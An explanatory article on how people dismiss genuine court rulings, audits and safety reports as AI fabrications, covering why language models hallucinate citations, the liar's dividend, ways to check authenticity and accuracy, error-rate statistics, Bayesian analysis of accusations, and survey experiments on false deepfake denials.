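# Dismissing genuine rulings, audits and safety reports as AI errors

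## What does it mean to dismiss a decision as an AI error?

AI systems that write text sometimes present invented facts, quotations and sources as real. Enough people now know this that anyone who dislikes a court ruling, an audit or a safety report can dismiss it by saying that a machine made it up, and sometimes that is true. Suppose that a small-claims court orders a landlord to return a tenant's deposit of $3,400. The judge's six-page ruling relies on clause 14 of the lease, dated photographs of the apartment and two earlier appeal decisions. The landlord refuses to pay and writes to the tenant, "AI makes things up, so this ruling cannot be trusted." The landlord has not pointed to a mistake in the ruling or offered any sign that AI was involved in it. The landlord's conclusion can still sound reasonable because AI does sometimes make things up.

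### Why language models invent things

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. Spelling and grammar follow patterns it can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by studying other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, base their explanation of AI fabrication, often called hallucination, on this difference. They prove that learning to predict text creates a pressure towards falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. In a simplified setting, they also find that the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20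 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often didn't answer.

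Fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. Models also now differ widely in how often they fabricate. In one round of *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on questions of Thai law, the models had to cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models never or almost never cited non-existent sections, while the small open model Qwen3-8B invented 19.2 percent of the sections it cited. The landlord's claim that "AI makes things up" fairly describes some of these models but, on this task, not others.

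When a model does invent a source, the result usually looks right, and the same theory suggests why. A citation to an American case has a fixed form: the names of the parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page and a year. The form is a pattern, and a model has met it countless times. Whether one particular combination of names and numbers exists is a one-off fact. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Volume 995 is real and a case does begin on page 348, but that case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

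Specific detail doesn't show that a chatbot's answer is correct either. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title with a university and a year, but all three titles and all three years were wrong. The researchers compare this to a student bluffing in a written exam, who writes "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". Readers tend to take a precise reference as a sign that somebody looked it up, but a language model can produce one without looking anything up.

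### The liar's dividend

The landlord's tactic is older than the trouble with chatbots. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) named it the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a person gets from calling true evidence fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron, both American law professors, posted a first draft in July 2018 and were writing about realistic forged audio and video. They argue that successfully warning the public about fakes also helps people who have been caught on genuine recordings, because those who learn that recordings can be forged will doubt genuine ones too. *Deep Fakes* links this to the use of "fake news" as a substitute for argument, and to most people's readiness to accept a convenient excuse for believing what they already believe.

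A denial of this kind is credible in proportion to how common people think fabrication is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts that into a formula. Call π the share of such recordings that a viewer takes to be fake. With nothing else to go on, π is also the doubt that hangs over any genuine recording. Now add detection software that catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine items. Leaving digital signatures aside, the doubt that remains over a recording that passes the detector is

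$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose viewers think that one recording in ten is fake, and a detector catches 80 percent of fakes with 5 percent false alarms. If the detector doesn't flag a recording, the chance that it is fake falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. Even one rough check of the item itself therefore removes most of the liar's dividend. The landlord is inviting people to rely on the base rate, π, without checking anything.

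Chesney and Citron wrote about recordings. The idea reached court rulings through *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a case in which New York lawyers filed a brief full of judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge who sanctioned them, Castel (2023), listed the harms of fake opinions, including the temptation for a future litigant to defy a real ruling by "disingenuously claiming doubt about its authenticity". According to Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, a Georgia appeals judge, Watkins (2025), repeated the warning two years later in *Shahid v. Esaam*. In the same opinion, Watkins threw out a real order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on cases that do not exist.

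A forged ruling should be easier to expose than a forged recording. A recording is evidence of an event, and people can always question whether the event took place. A ruling has force because a court issued it, and the court keeps a record of what it issues. Much of the suspicion therefore shifts to how the institution produced its text.

### Authenticity, authorship and accuracy

"This ruling cannot be trusted" could mean that the court never issued it, that the court let a machine do the work, or that the ruling contains mistakes. Evidence that settles one of these claims may not help settle another.

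An *authenticity challenge* is the claim that a document does not come from the institution it appears to come from. The landlord would prove it by showing that the court's docket has no such case, or that the ruling on file there has a different text. A certified copy from the clerk that matches the tenant's copy would refute it. Forged official documents circulate. In 2026 a notice with state seals and a fabricated signature announced that the governor of Mississippi was restricting trail rides and bonfires. The state's Department of Public Safety disowned the notice and told people to check official channels (Bureau of AI, *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, 2026).

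An answer from the supposed issuer is better evidence than the look of the file. Lead Stories (2026), in *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27*, judged a supposed government memo fake because four online AI detectors all rated the image as very likely machine-made. Those ratings are good reason for suspicion, but detectors make mistakes. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, advises courts to treat a positive result as grounds for a closer look, not as proof of fabrication.

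In an *authorship challenge*, the landlord accepts that the court issued the ruling but claims that an AI system decided the case or wrote the ruling. These are separate complaints. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) described interim guidance for the US federal courts that cautions judges against handing core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. If the judge used a chatbot to find the two appeal decisions, then read them and made up her own mind, her decision was AI-assisted, but she is still responsible for it. To prove the more serious charge, that AI decided the case, the landlord would need something like an admission from the judge's staff or a chat log in which the outcome first appears. The judge could refute it with her notes and early drafts, or with a recording of the hearing in which she gave the same result for the same reasons. Because the court holds nearly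 all of this evidence, an outsider can seldom prove an authorship challenge alone, but the court can often settle one by explaining how it produced the ruling.

A fabricated citation in the ruling would be a weaker clue to who wrote it than it seems, because judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft their orders. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) noted that a lawyer had apparently drafted the bad order in *Shahid*. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports another Georgia order of this kind, drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney. In a murder case that reached the state's supreme court, Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, found that a prosecutor had cited non-existent cases in a brief and had then largely prepared the order denying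 the defendant a new trial. If the landlord's ruling was drafted this way, the judge can fairly be criticized for signing a party's draft without checking it, which is a serious failing but doesn't show that the judge let a machine decide the case.

An *accuracy challenge* is the claim that a document contains particular errors, whoever or whatever wrote it. Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations in real court filings into five kinds, and the landlord could use their list as a set of questions about each of the two appeal decisions:

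- Does the case exist?
- Do the case name and the volume and page numbers belong to the same case?
- Is the passage on the page that the judge gives?
- Do the quoted words appear there?
- Does the decision support the point for which the judge cites it?

The landlord, the tenant and a law librarian would all agree on the answers to the first four questions. The fifth takes reading and some judgment. The same look-up proves or refutes the challenge, and nobody needs to know how the judge wrote the ruling.

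Software can help with the search, within limits. Liu and colleagues gave AI models excerpts from legal briefs, most of them real briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, equipped with search tools, caught 84.4 percent of the errors overall but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references. Given that overall catch rate, its combined score of 55 percent for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that more than half of its alarms were false. A person still has to check any citation the tool flags against the law report.

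A successful accuracy challenge may or may not change the result. If one of the two appeal decisions turns out not to exist, the landlord has a real grievance, and a higher court would have to consider whether clause 14, the photographs and the other decision are enough to support the order. The appeals court in *Shahid* sent the case back for a new hearing.

The landlord's sentence persuades by mixing these claims. The landlord cites the fact that models invent things, which bears on accuracy, and hints that a machine wrote the ruling. The landlord then concludes that the ruling can be ignored, which would follow only if it were a forgery. A genuine ruling that contains a mistake ordinarily binds the parties until a court sets it aside.

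### Pretext

A reason given for rejecting a decision is a pretext if it does not rest on the facts of that decision and serves another aim. If the landlord never meant to pay and would have used any excuse, "AI makes things up" is a pretext. This is hard to show, because the landlord may have read alarming stories about chatbots and believed them. Motive is also a poor guide to whether the ruling is sound. A landlord who wants only to delay payment might look up the two appeal decisions and discover that one of them is invented.

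It makes more sense to examine the objection than the objector. Does it name something about this ruling, and could somebody check it? Dashti proposes much the same threshold for digital evidence at the International Criminal Court. There, a party who says only that AI exists, or that videos can be faked, would not trigger a special review. A party who pointed to a missing original file, inconsistent metadata or a gap in the chain of custody would. The objector has to state a concrete reason and does not have to prove it. (What courts demand in practice is a matter for the rules of evidence.)

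By this standard, the landlord could properly object that the second decision cited on page 4 is not in the law reports, even if that turned out to be wrong. Objecting that "AI makes things up" would not meet the standard, because that applies equally to every ruling of the past few years, including any the landlord won.

The test is harder to apply if the landlord writes that page 5 of the ruling discusses a garage, that the apartment has no garage, and that the judge should say whether a chatbot drafted the page. Anyone can check whether there is a garage, but only the court can say whether a chatbot drafted the page. Dashti would set a lower threshold where the other side holds the records, and that seems right for authorship challenges. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers lack access to the commercial legal databases, so "I cannot find this case anywhere, please send me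 a copy" ought to count as specific. An objection that fails the test does not show bad faith. It shows that the objector has not yet given a reason to doubt this ruling, though they may still do so.

Many claims that a decision is an AI error are easy to believe. Besides the Georgia orders, two US federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their chambers had issued faulty opinions prepared with AI. One of them, in a letter that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, called the document "a draft that should have never been docketed". Outside the courts, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents and embarrassed governments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that false citations in court papers are still increasing. It is harder to say how often they end up in rulings,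 at least in the US federal courts, whose administrative office told the Senate that it knew of such incidents only anecdotally and kept no national count.

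## What does a general AI error rate say about one particular decision?

The landlord could try to strengthen the objection by citing an error rate. Published rates of invented legal sources range from almost zero to two thirds, so the landlord could find one to support nearly any argument. But each rate describes particular models on a particular task. The landlord instead needs an error rate for rulings by judges who may have used a model and may have checked its output.

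### Why measured rates differ

Liu and colleagues measured one such rate for American case law. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist, or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25 percent wrong. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, got 1.23 percent wrong, and the newer GPT-5.1 got 6.57 percent wrong. The researchers modelled their prompts on filings in which courts had already found fabrications, so everyday requests might give lower rates. Their definition also leaves out real cases that a model misdescribes, and counting those would raise the rates.

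Hallucination rates were much higher on essay questions from the Japanese bar exam. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that several models, including OpenAI's o3, mentioned in their answers, and marked 66.9 percent of the precedents and 14.8 percent of the laws as hallucinated. This definition is wider than the American one because a real precedent also counted as hallucinated if the model's quotation contradicted the original. The gap between laws and precedents fits the theory that models do worst on facts that were rare in their training data, since lawyers quote the main codes constantly but rarely quote most precedents.

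Search tools can also reduce the error rate, provided the model uses them. In the *NitiBench+* test on Thai law, proprietary models that could search the statutes invented almost none or none of the sections they cited. A family of small Thai models had the same tool but rarely or never used it, and invented between 2.0 and 23.8 percent of the sections they cited.

Some researchers measure errors per query rather than per citation. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites that range to dispute the belief that such tools are safe. The range isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 1.23 percent, which is a rate per citation.

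A measured error rate can depend more on the reference list than on the model. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) took 400 answers by four commercial models to questions of Ukrainian law and checked whether the cited statutes appeared in a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15 to 21 percent of the citations looked hallucinated. With a far larger version built ten weeks later, the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. The early version had flagged 54 different citations, and all 54 were to real statute articles.

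### Charlotin's count of court cases

The number people quote most often about AI in court is a count of court decisions about AI fabrications. It comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. The database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 23, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him in the ABA Journal.

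Nearly all the listed cases concern what a party filed, not what a judge wrote. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the list on October 12, when it had 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* confirms that the documented cases include judges' own orders, but Vaquill's breakdown doesn't count judges separately. The remaining 20 or so American entries include judges, expert witnesses and prosecutors. The number involving judges could exceed 20, because an entry marked "Lawyer; Judge" is counted under lawyers. Judges appear to be a very small part of the list, but getting an exact figure would require reading the individual entries.

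Nobody knows how many filings or rulings people have prepared with AI, so these counts can't be turned into an error rate. A count of 2,334 bad filings would be 1 percent of 233,400 but only about 0.01 percent of 23 million. The count is also selective. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference, and normally only if it found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but silently ignored. It makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which someone alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred British cases by adding suspected ones to confirmed ones.

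A running total can only go up, so it is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. The quarterly figures Robert reports for 2026 fell from 462 cases to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The fall may shrink as he finds older decisions, and courts may also be writing less about a problem that has become familiar.

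### From a model's errors to a court's errors

Suppose the worst for the tenant: the judge had GPT-5.1 draft the ruling, and each citation had the 6.57 percent chance of being false that Liu and colleagues measured. If errors strike independently, the chance that at least one of the two appeal decisions is false is 12.7 percent. For a draft with ten citations it would be 49 percent. (Real errors probably cluster in bad drafts, which would lower both figures.)

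Now suppose that the judge's clerk looks up every citation and catches 95 percent of the false ones. With *n* citations, a raw error rate *r* and a catch rate *c*, the chance that a false citation survives into the ruling is

$$1-\bigl(1-r(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

For two citations this comes to about 0.7 percent, and for ten about 3.2 percent. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but the chance of a faulty ruling has fallen by more than 90 percent. A reader who knows only the model's error rate can't tell whether that chance is 12.7 percent or 0.7 percent.

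The result depends heavily on *c*, and "a person reviewed it" can describe very different amounts of work. In *Smith v. Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case in Charlotin's database, a supervising lawyer reviewed four memoranda for style and grammar before signing them. Three of the cited cases did not exist, and the review had a catch rate of zero for that kind of error. A clerk who looks up each reference in a law database should catch nearly every non-existent case, but may well miss a real case that is described wrongly.

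Having another model do the check adds a second error rate, as AI graders do in safety evaluations. In one example from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), the researchers changed a correct page reference from 364 to 371. GPT-5 accepted the citation, even though the quotation was about reading statements in context and page 371 discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with search tools missed about one in six passages that misdescribed a real case.

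The number relevant to the landlord is the share of this court's published rulings that cite a fabricated authority after whatever checking the court does. Model benchmarks can't provide that number, but someone could estimate it by looking up every citation in a sample of those rulings.

### What an accusation adds

Even an accurate error rate for the court would only be a starting point, because the landlord's accusation is also evidence. Losers presumably complain more often about faulty rulings than about sound ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the accusation should change the probability that the ruling is wrong.

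All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 rulings, 30 percent are AI-assisted, and 2 percent of the assisted ones contain a fabricated authority. For simplicity, none of the others do. That makes 60 faulty rulings, so the starting probability that any one ruling is faulty is 0.6 percent. Losing parties allege fabrication in 90 percent of the faulty rulings and 10 percent of the sound ones. Somebody then looks up every authority in each challenged ruling. The look-up fails to find an authority in 98 percent of the faulty rulings and, because databases have gaps, in 1 percent of the sound ones.

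| | All rulings | Loser alleges fabrication | Of those, look-up fails to find an authority | Of those, look-up finds every authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 54 | 53 | 1 |
| Sound | 9,940 | 994 | 10 | 984 |
| Share faulty | 0.6% | 5.2% | 84% | 0.1% |

The accusation raises the probability of an error to only about 5.2 percent, even though losers are nine times as likely to make it when it is true. Sound rulings are so much more common that the tenth of them that draw the accusation far outnumber the nine tenths of faulty rulings that do. The look-up takes a few minutes and changes the probability much more, raising it to 84 percent or lowering it to 0.1 percent.

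The same calculation is quicker in odds, the ratio of faulty rulings to sound ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{accusation})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accusation})}=\frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{accusation}\mid\text{faulty})}{P(\text{accusation}\mid\text{sound})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress in *Phantom Evidence* that its size depends mostly on the denominator, which is how often the sign appears when the thing it is supposed to reveal is absent. If losing parties blamed AI in half of all sound rulings, the 5.2 percent would drop to about 1.1 percent. The more often people make the accusation without grounds, the less it helps someone who has found a real fabrication but gives no details.

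How specific the complaint is also matters. The landlord has a copy of the ruling and a strong reason to look for a fake citation in it. Suppose that losers name the fake citation in 80 percent of the faulty rulings and complain only in general terms in another 10 percent. Losers with sound rulings have no fake citation to name, but suppose 10 percent of them also complain in general terms. General complaints then come from 6 faulty rulings and 994 sound ones, so the probability that a ruling with such a complaint is faulty is back at 0.6 percent. On these numbers, "AI makes things up" is no evidence of a fake citation when it comes from someone who could have checked.

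The example starts from a low error rate, and a higher one would make the accusation more credible. Suppose 20 percent of rulings were faulty, which would be a scandal for any court, and losers still made the accusation against 90 percent of faulty rulings and 10 percent of sound ones. The accusation alone would then raise the probability of a fault to about 69 percent, and it would be reasonable to take it seriously. The look-up would still be stronger evidence than the accusation. If it found every authority, the probability would fall from 69 percent to about 4 percent.

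A failed search is weaker evidence when the database is incomplete. If the database missed an authority in 20 percent of the sound rulings, a failed search would raise the probability from 5.2 percent to 21 percent instead of 84. Ovcharov's first database was at least that incomplete. Even with the larger one, Ovcharov could not classify one citation. Its number fell within the range of the code, but the article appeared in no edition of the legislation registry. It might have been repealed, or the model might have invented it.

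So a failed search calls for a second one in records from a different source. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) shows how much a second check can help in the related problem of detecting AI-made images. When a flag from any one of five detectors was enough to label an image fake, 28 percent of the genuine photographs were mislabeled. Requiring two detectors to agree cut this to 2 percent, while the share of fakes caught fell only from 98 to 91.5 percent. The gain depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Likewise, if two legal databases copy the same incomplete archive, searching the second adds nothing. Finding a different case at the cited page of the cited volume is better evidence than a failed search in either database.

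*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool for a first search for American cases. The tool is on CourtListener, an open archive of court opinions run by the non-profit Free Law Project. It shows whether a case exists and where to read it, but not whether the case supports the point it is cited for. A related service for developers matches citations against more than 18 million in the archive.

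### How much each sign of AI use proves

If the search does find an error, the landlord may also want to argue that it came from AI. The same ratio applies, so an error is evidence of AI only to the extent that people rarely make it without AI. Good figures for unaided human error are scarce, so the ranking here rests partly on judgment.

A citation to a case that does not exist is the strongest sign of an AI error. People did invent citations before chatbots, and Liu and colleagues point to one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009, but they describe such fabrications as rare. The main innocent explanation is a typing error, but then there is usually a real case of the same name with a similar reference. In a 2025 Hawaii appeal in Charlotin's database, a lawyer cited "Greenspan v. Greenspan" with references to two series of law reports. Hawaii has no case of that name, and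 the references led to two other, unrelated cases, which a typing error is unlikely to produce.

How strongly a false quotation suggests an AI error depends on how far it departs from the source. In an Israeli case from May 2025, a party quoted one of the judge's own earlier judgments, but she found that the words were not in it and that it didn't deal with the question at issue. A person working from the text would hardly produce that by accident. But people do change a word or two when they copy by hand or quote from memory. Liu and colleagues made the false quotations for their test by swapping a word or two for synonyms, and nobody could tell the results from ordinary human carelessness.

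Citing a real case for something it did not decide is weak evidence of AI use. Models do this often, but advocates have always stretched precedents to suit their clients, and judges on the same panel can disagree about what an earlier case held. Liu and colleagues' checking tool also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers filed in state supreme courts before language models were in use. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), a federal appeals court found that one brief misrepresented thirteen cases and cited two that did not exist. The two nonexistent cases are much better evidence of AI use than the thirteen misrepresented ones.

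Awkward style is the weakest sign of AI use. In *Mescall v. Renaissance at Antiquity*, a 2023 North Carolina case, the defendants alleged that AI had written parts of a filing by someone without a lawyer. Charlotin's entry records incoherent pleadings but no specific fabricated case or quotation, and people without lawyers filed incoherent pleadings long before 2022. Smooth prose isn't conclusive either. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers took 32 percent of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Style can still support stronger evidence. In the British tax case *Harber v. HMRC* (2023), the nine tribunal decisions that a taxpayer cited did not exist, and their summaries also contained American spellings.

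Charlotin's database can't be used to test this ranking, because in most entries the court inferred from the errors themselves that AI was involved. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 American entries for lawyers list the AI tool only as "Implied". The Georgia orders also suggest that when a ruling contains AI errors, the chatbot may have been used by a lawyer.

### When it is reasonable to doubt a whole class of documents

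Still, people who can't look anything up may have good reason to doubt even a genuine ruling. A tidy ruling with precise references once took about as much work to fake as to write. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare the change to inflation: when convincing text takes almost no effort to produce, looking convincing is weaker evidence that a document is sound. Readers who can't tell good documents from bad have to judge each by the average of its class. If that average has fallen, they should trust every document less, including the sound ones, which is unfair to careful judges but not irrational.

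The argument holds for a reader who cannot check the document or rely on anyone else who has. This includes someone who receives an unsigned file and has no issuer to ask. It also includes a person without a lawyer who sees a citation to an unpublished decision available only in a paid database, at least until the court or the other side supplies a copy. An outsider reading an audit whose working papers are confidential may remain in this position permanently.

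A reader who judges a ruling by its class should lower their confidence only as far as that class's error rate warrants. In the invented example, a reader who checks nothing should still be 99.4 percent confident that a ruling contains no fabricated authority. Wholesale disbelief would be justified only for a class in which fabrication is common, such as precedents that a model recalled from memory for a Japanese bar exam essay. The class must also match the ruling, so a rate for unchecked chatbot drafts is no basis for discounting rulings whose citations a clerk has looked up.

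Most readers of a court ruling can also rely on someone else's check. The losing party has a copy of the ruling, a motive to find errors in it, and usually a few weeks to appeal. If that party has searched properly and still can't name a false citation, even a reader who has never read a law report has good reason to think there isn't one. The inference is weaker if the loser had no lawyer and no access to a legal database, or gave up because an appeal would cost more than the $3,400 at stake.

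## Does blaming AI persuade people?

The best experiments on this question study politicians who call a true story fake. This wins them modest support when the story is in writing, and usually none when there is video. No published experiment seems to have tested the landlord's version, in which the losing side blames AI for an institution's written findings, so its effect has to be inferred from the experiments on politicians and a few related studies.

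### What happens when a politician calls a true story fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The four politicians used, two Democrats and two Republicans, were no longer active. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* lists them as Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. The researchers cropped news banners out of the clips so that people would react to the politician, not the channel.

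In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or denied the story in a statement the researchers had written. If the story was written, he called it false and misleading, and if it was a video, he called it a deepfake, a realistic forgery made with AI. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true. The researchers based it on the response of a Spanish foreign minister, who was shown photographs of police violence in Catalonia and said he had seen fake ones. The other version blamed political opponents, as an American mayor had done when recordings of his insults came out. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

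Two of the experiments compared text with video, and the second repeated the first. The figures are gains in support compared with saying nothing, measured in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 means that the average person who read a denial was more supportive than about 58 percent of those who read none.

| | Text, "hard to know what's true" | Text, blames opponents | Video, "hard to know what's true" | Video, blames opponents |
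|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 (2,503 people) | 0.19 | 0.15 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| November 2022 (4,432 people) | 0.24 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

Across all four experiments, the gains for written stories averaged 0.17 for the first version and 0.21 for the second. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of those who read a transcript without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial.

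Much of this was reduced hostility. In November 2022, 72 percent of people from the opposing party strongly disagreed that they would support a politician who had stayed silent. After the "hard to know" denial, 55 percent strongly disagreed, and most of the drop was offset by more people choosing "disagree".

The only successful denial of a video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 percent to 8 percent. Schiff and colleagues suggest both as possible explanations but can't tell which is right. They also acknowledge that the comparison between text and video is imperfect. A listener can more easily believe that a story is false than that somebody went to the trouble of forging a video.

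Still, people seem to give less weight to a written scandal, whether true or false. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed invented scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice to 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. A denial has less damage to undo if a written accusation does less harm to begin with.

### Does it help to blame AI?

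A politician might gain just as much by saying "I didn't do it". The remaining experiment of the five, with 2,996 people and only written stories, compared the "hard to know" denial with a flat denial and an apology. The "hard to know" denial beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. The flat denial beat it by 0.05, but that difference and the gap between the two denials could both be due to chance. With about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more, so it doesn't settle whether talk of misinformation adds anything to an ordinary denial. The landlord, too, might do just as well by writing "the judge got it wrong".

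The written denials that worked did not blame AI either. Only denials of video did, and they mostly failed. The nearest evidence for text comes from experiments with AI labels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read an article about public policy with or without an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved readers' views by almost ten points. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, although most readers believed the label.

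So readers may rate a text as less accurate because AI wrote it and still be persuaded by its arguments. If the same is true of rulings, the landlord could convince the neighbours that a chatbot wrote all six pages, and they could still think the tenant should get the deposit back. But the articles in these experiments argued for policies. A ruling depends more on its sources, so a reader who distrusts them has less reason to agree with it.

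### Newer evidence on video, and accusers who are not politicians

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as resistant to false deepfake claims as earlier results implied. In early 2024 they showed each of 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk, then gave them a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologized. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, participants rated one politician 4.4 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology, and the other 4.1 and 3.0.

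That is a gap of about one standard deviation, several times larger than any in the American experiments, but comparing the lie with an apology makes it look more effective, because an apology concedes that the video is real. Without a third group in which the politician said nothing, nobody can tell how much of the gap arose because the deepfake claim helped the politician and how much because the apology hurt. Schiff and colleagues had no apology condition for video, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict.

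Participants also rated whether the clip was technically manipulated, from 1 for "not manipulated" through 4 for "undecided" to 7. For one of the politicians, people who had just read the apology gave an average rating of 4.09, close to "undecided". That result is worrying whatever the comparison, because the politician had acknowledged the video.

*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested accusations from a supposed fact-checker. Participants in the Netherlands, 788 of whom completed both waves of the study, saw an authentic political video about the European Union's Green Deal. Some then saw a bogus fact-check saying that the video either contained misinformation or was a deepfake. These accusations made the video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. A bogus fact-check shown three days after the video also reduced its credibility. Support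 for the policies in the video did not change.

Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one. Saying "the judge's citations contain some mistakes" may therefore damage a ruling more than saying "a machine made it all up", particularly if the claim seems to come from somebody who, unlike the landlord, has no stake in the case.

### Uncertainty and loyalty

Schiff and colleagues propose two ways a politician's false denial of a report could work. In the first, which they call informational uncertainty, the listener wants to know the truth. A reminder that fakes are common makes the report look like weaker evidence, so the listener thinks less badly of the politician. This is the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron described it, and it should work best on people with no strong feelings about the politician.

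The other route, oppositional rallying, depends on listeners who already like the politician and don't want to stop. The denial gives them an excuse to continue their support and an enemy to be angry with. They may come to believe the denial or just repeat it out of loyalty. The researchers expected this to work mainly on members of the politician's own party.

The results don't separate the routes nearly as clearly. Blaming opponents raised support most within the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support in the opposing party by 0.17. Once the researchers left out inattentive participants, the difference between the parties could have been chance. The "hard to know" version had no special effect on independents. The two versions may be better understood as two wordings that each give some listeners a reason to doubt and others a reason to stay loyal.

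Whether a denial changes what people believe is also less clear than one might expect. In the last experiment, 44 percent of those who read no denial agreed that the politician "really said" the words. Either denial cut this to about 35 percent. Three earlier experiments had found gains in support with no clear change in belief, although they asked more vaguely whether people believed "the story". In the German experiment, people who read the deepfake claim did come to think the video more likely to be fake. Yet by the researchers' own estimate, this accounts for only about a sixth of the politicians' advantage over those who apologized. (The estimate assumes that nothing else links the two ratings, such as a participant simply taking to one of the speakers.)

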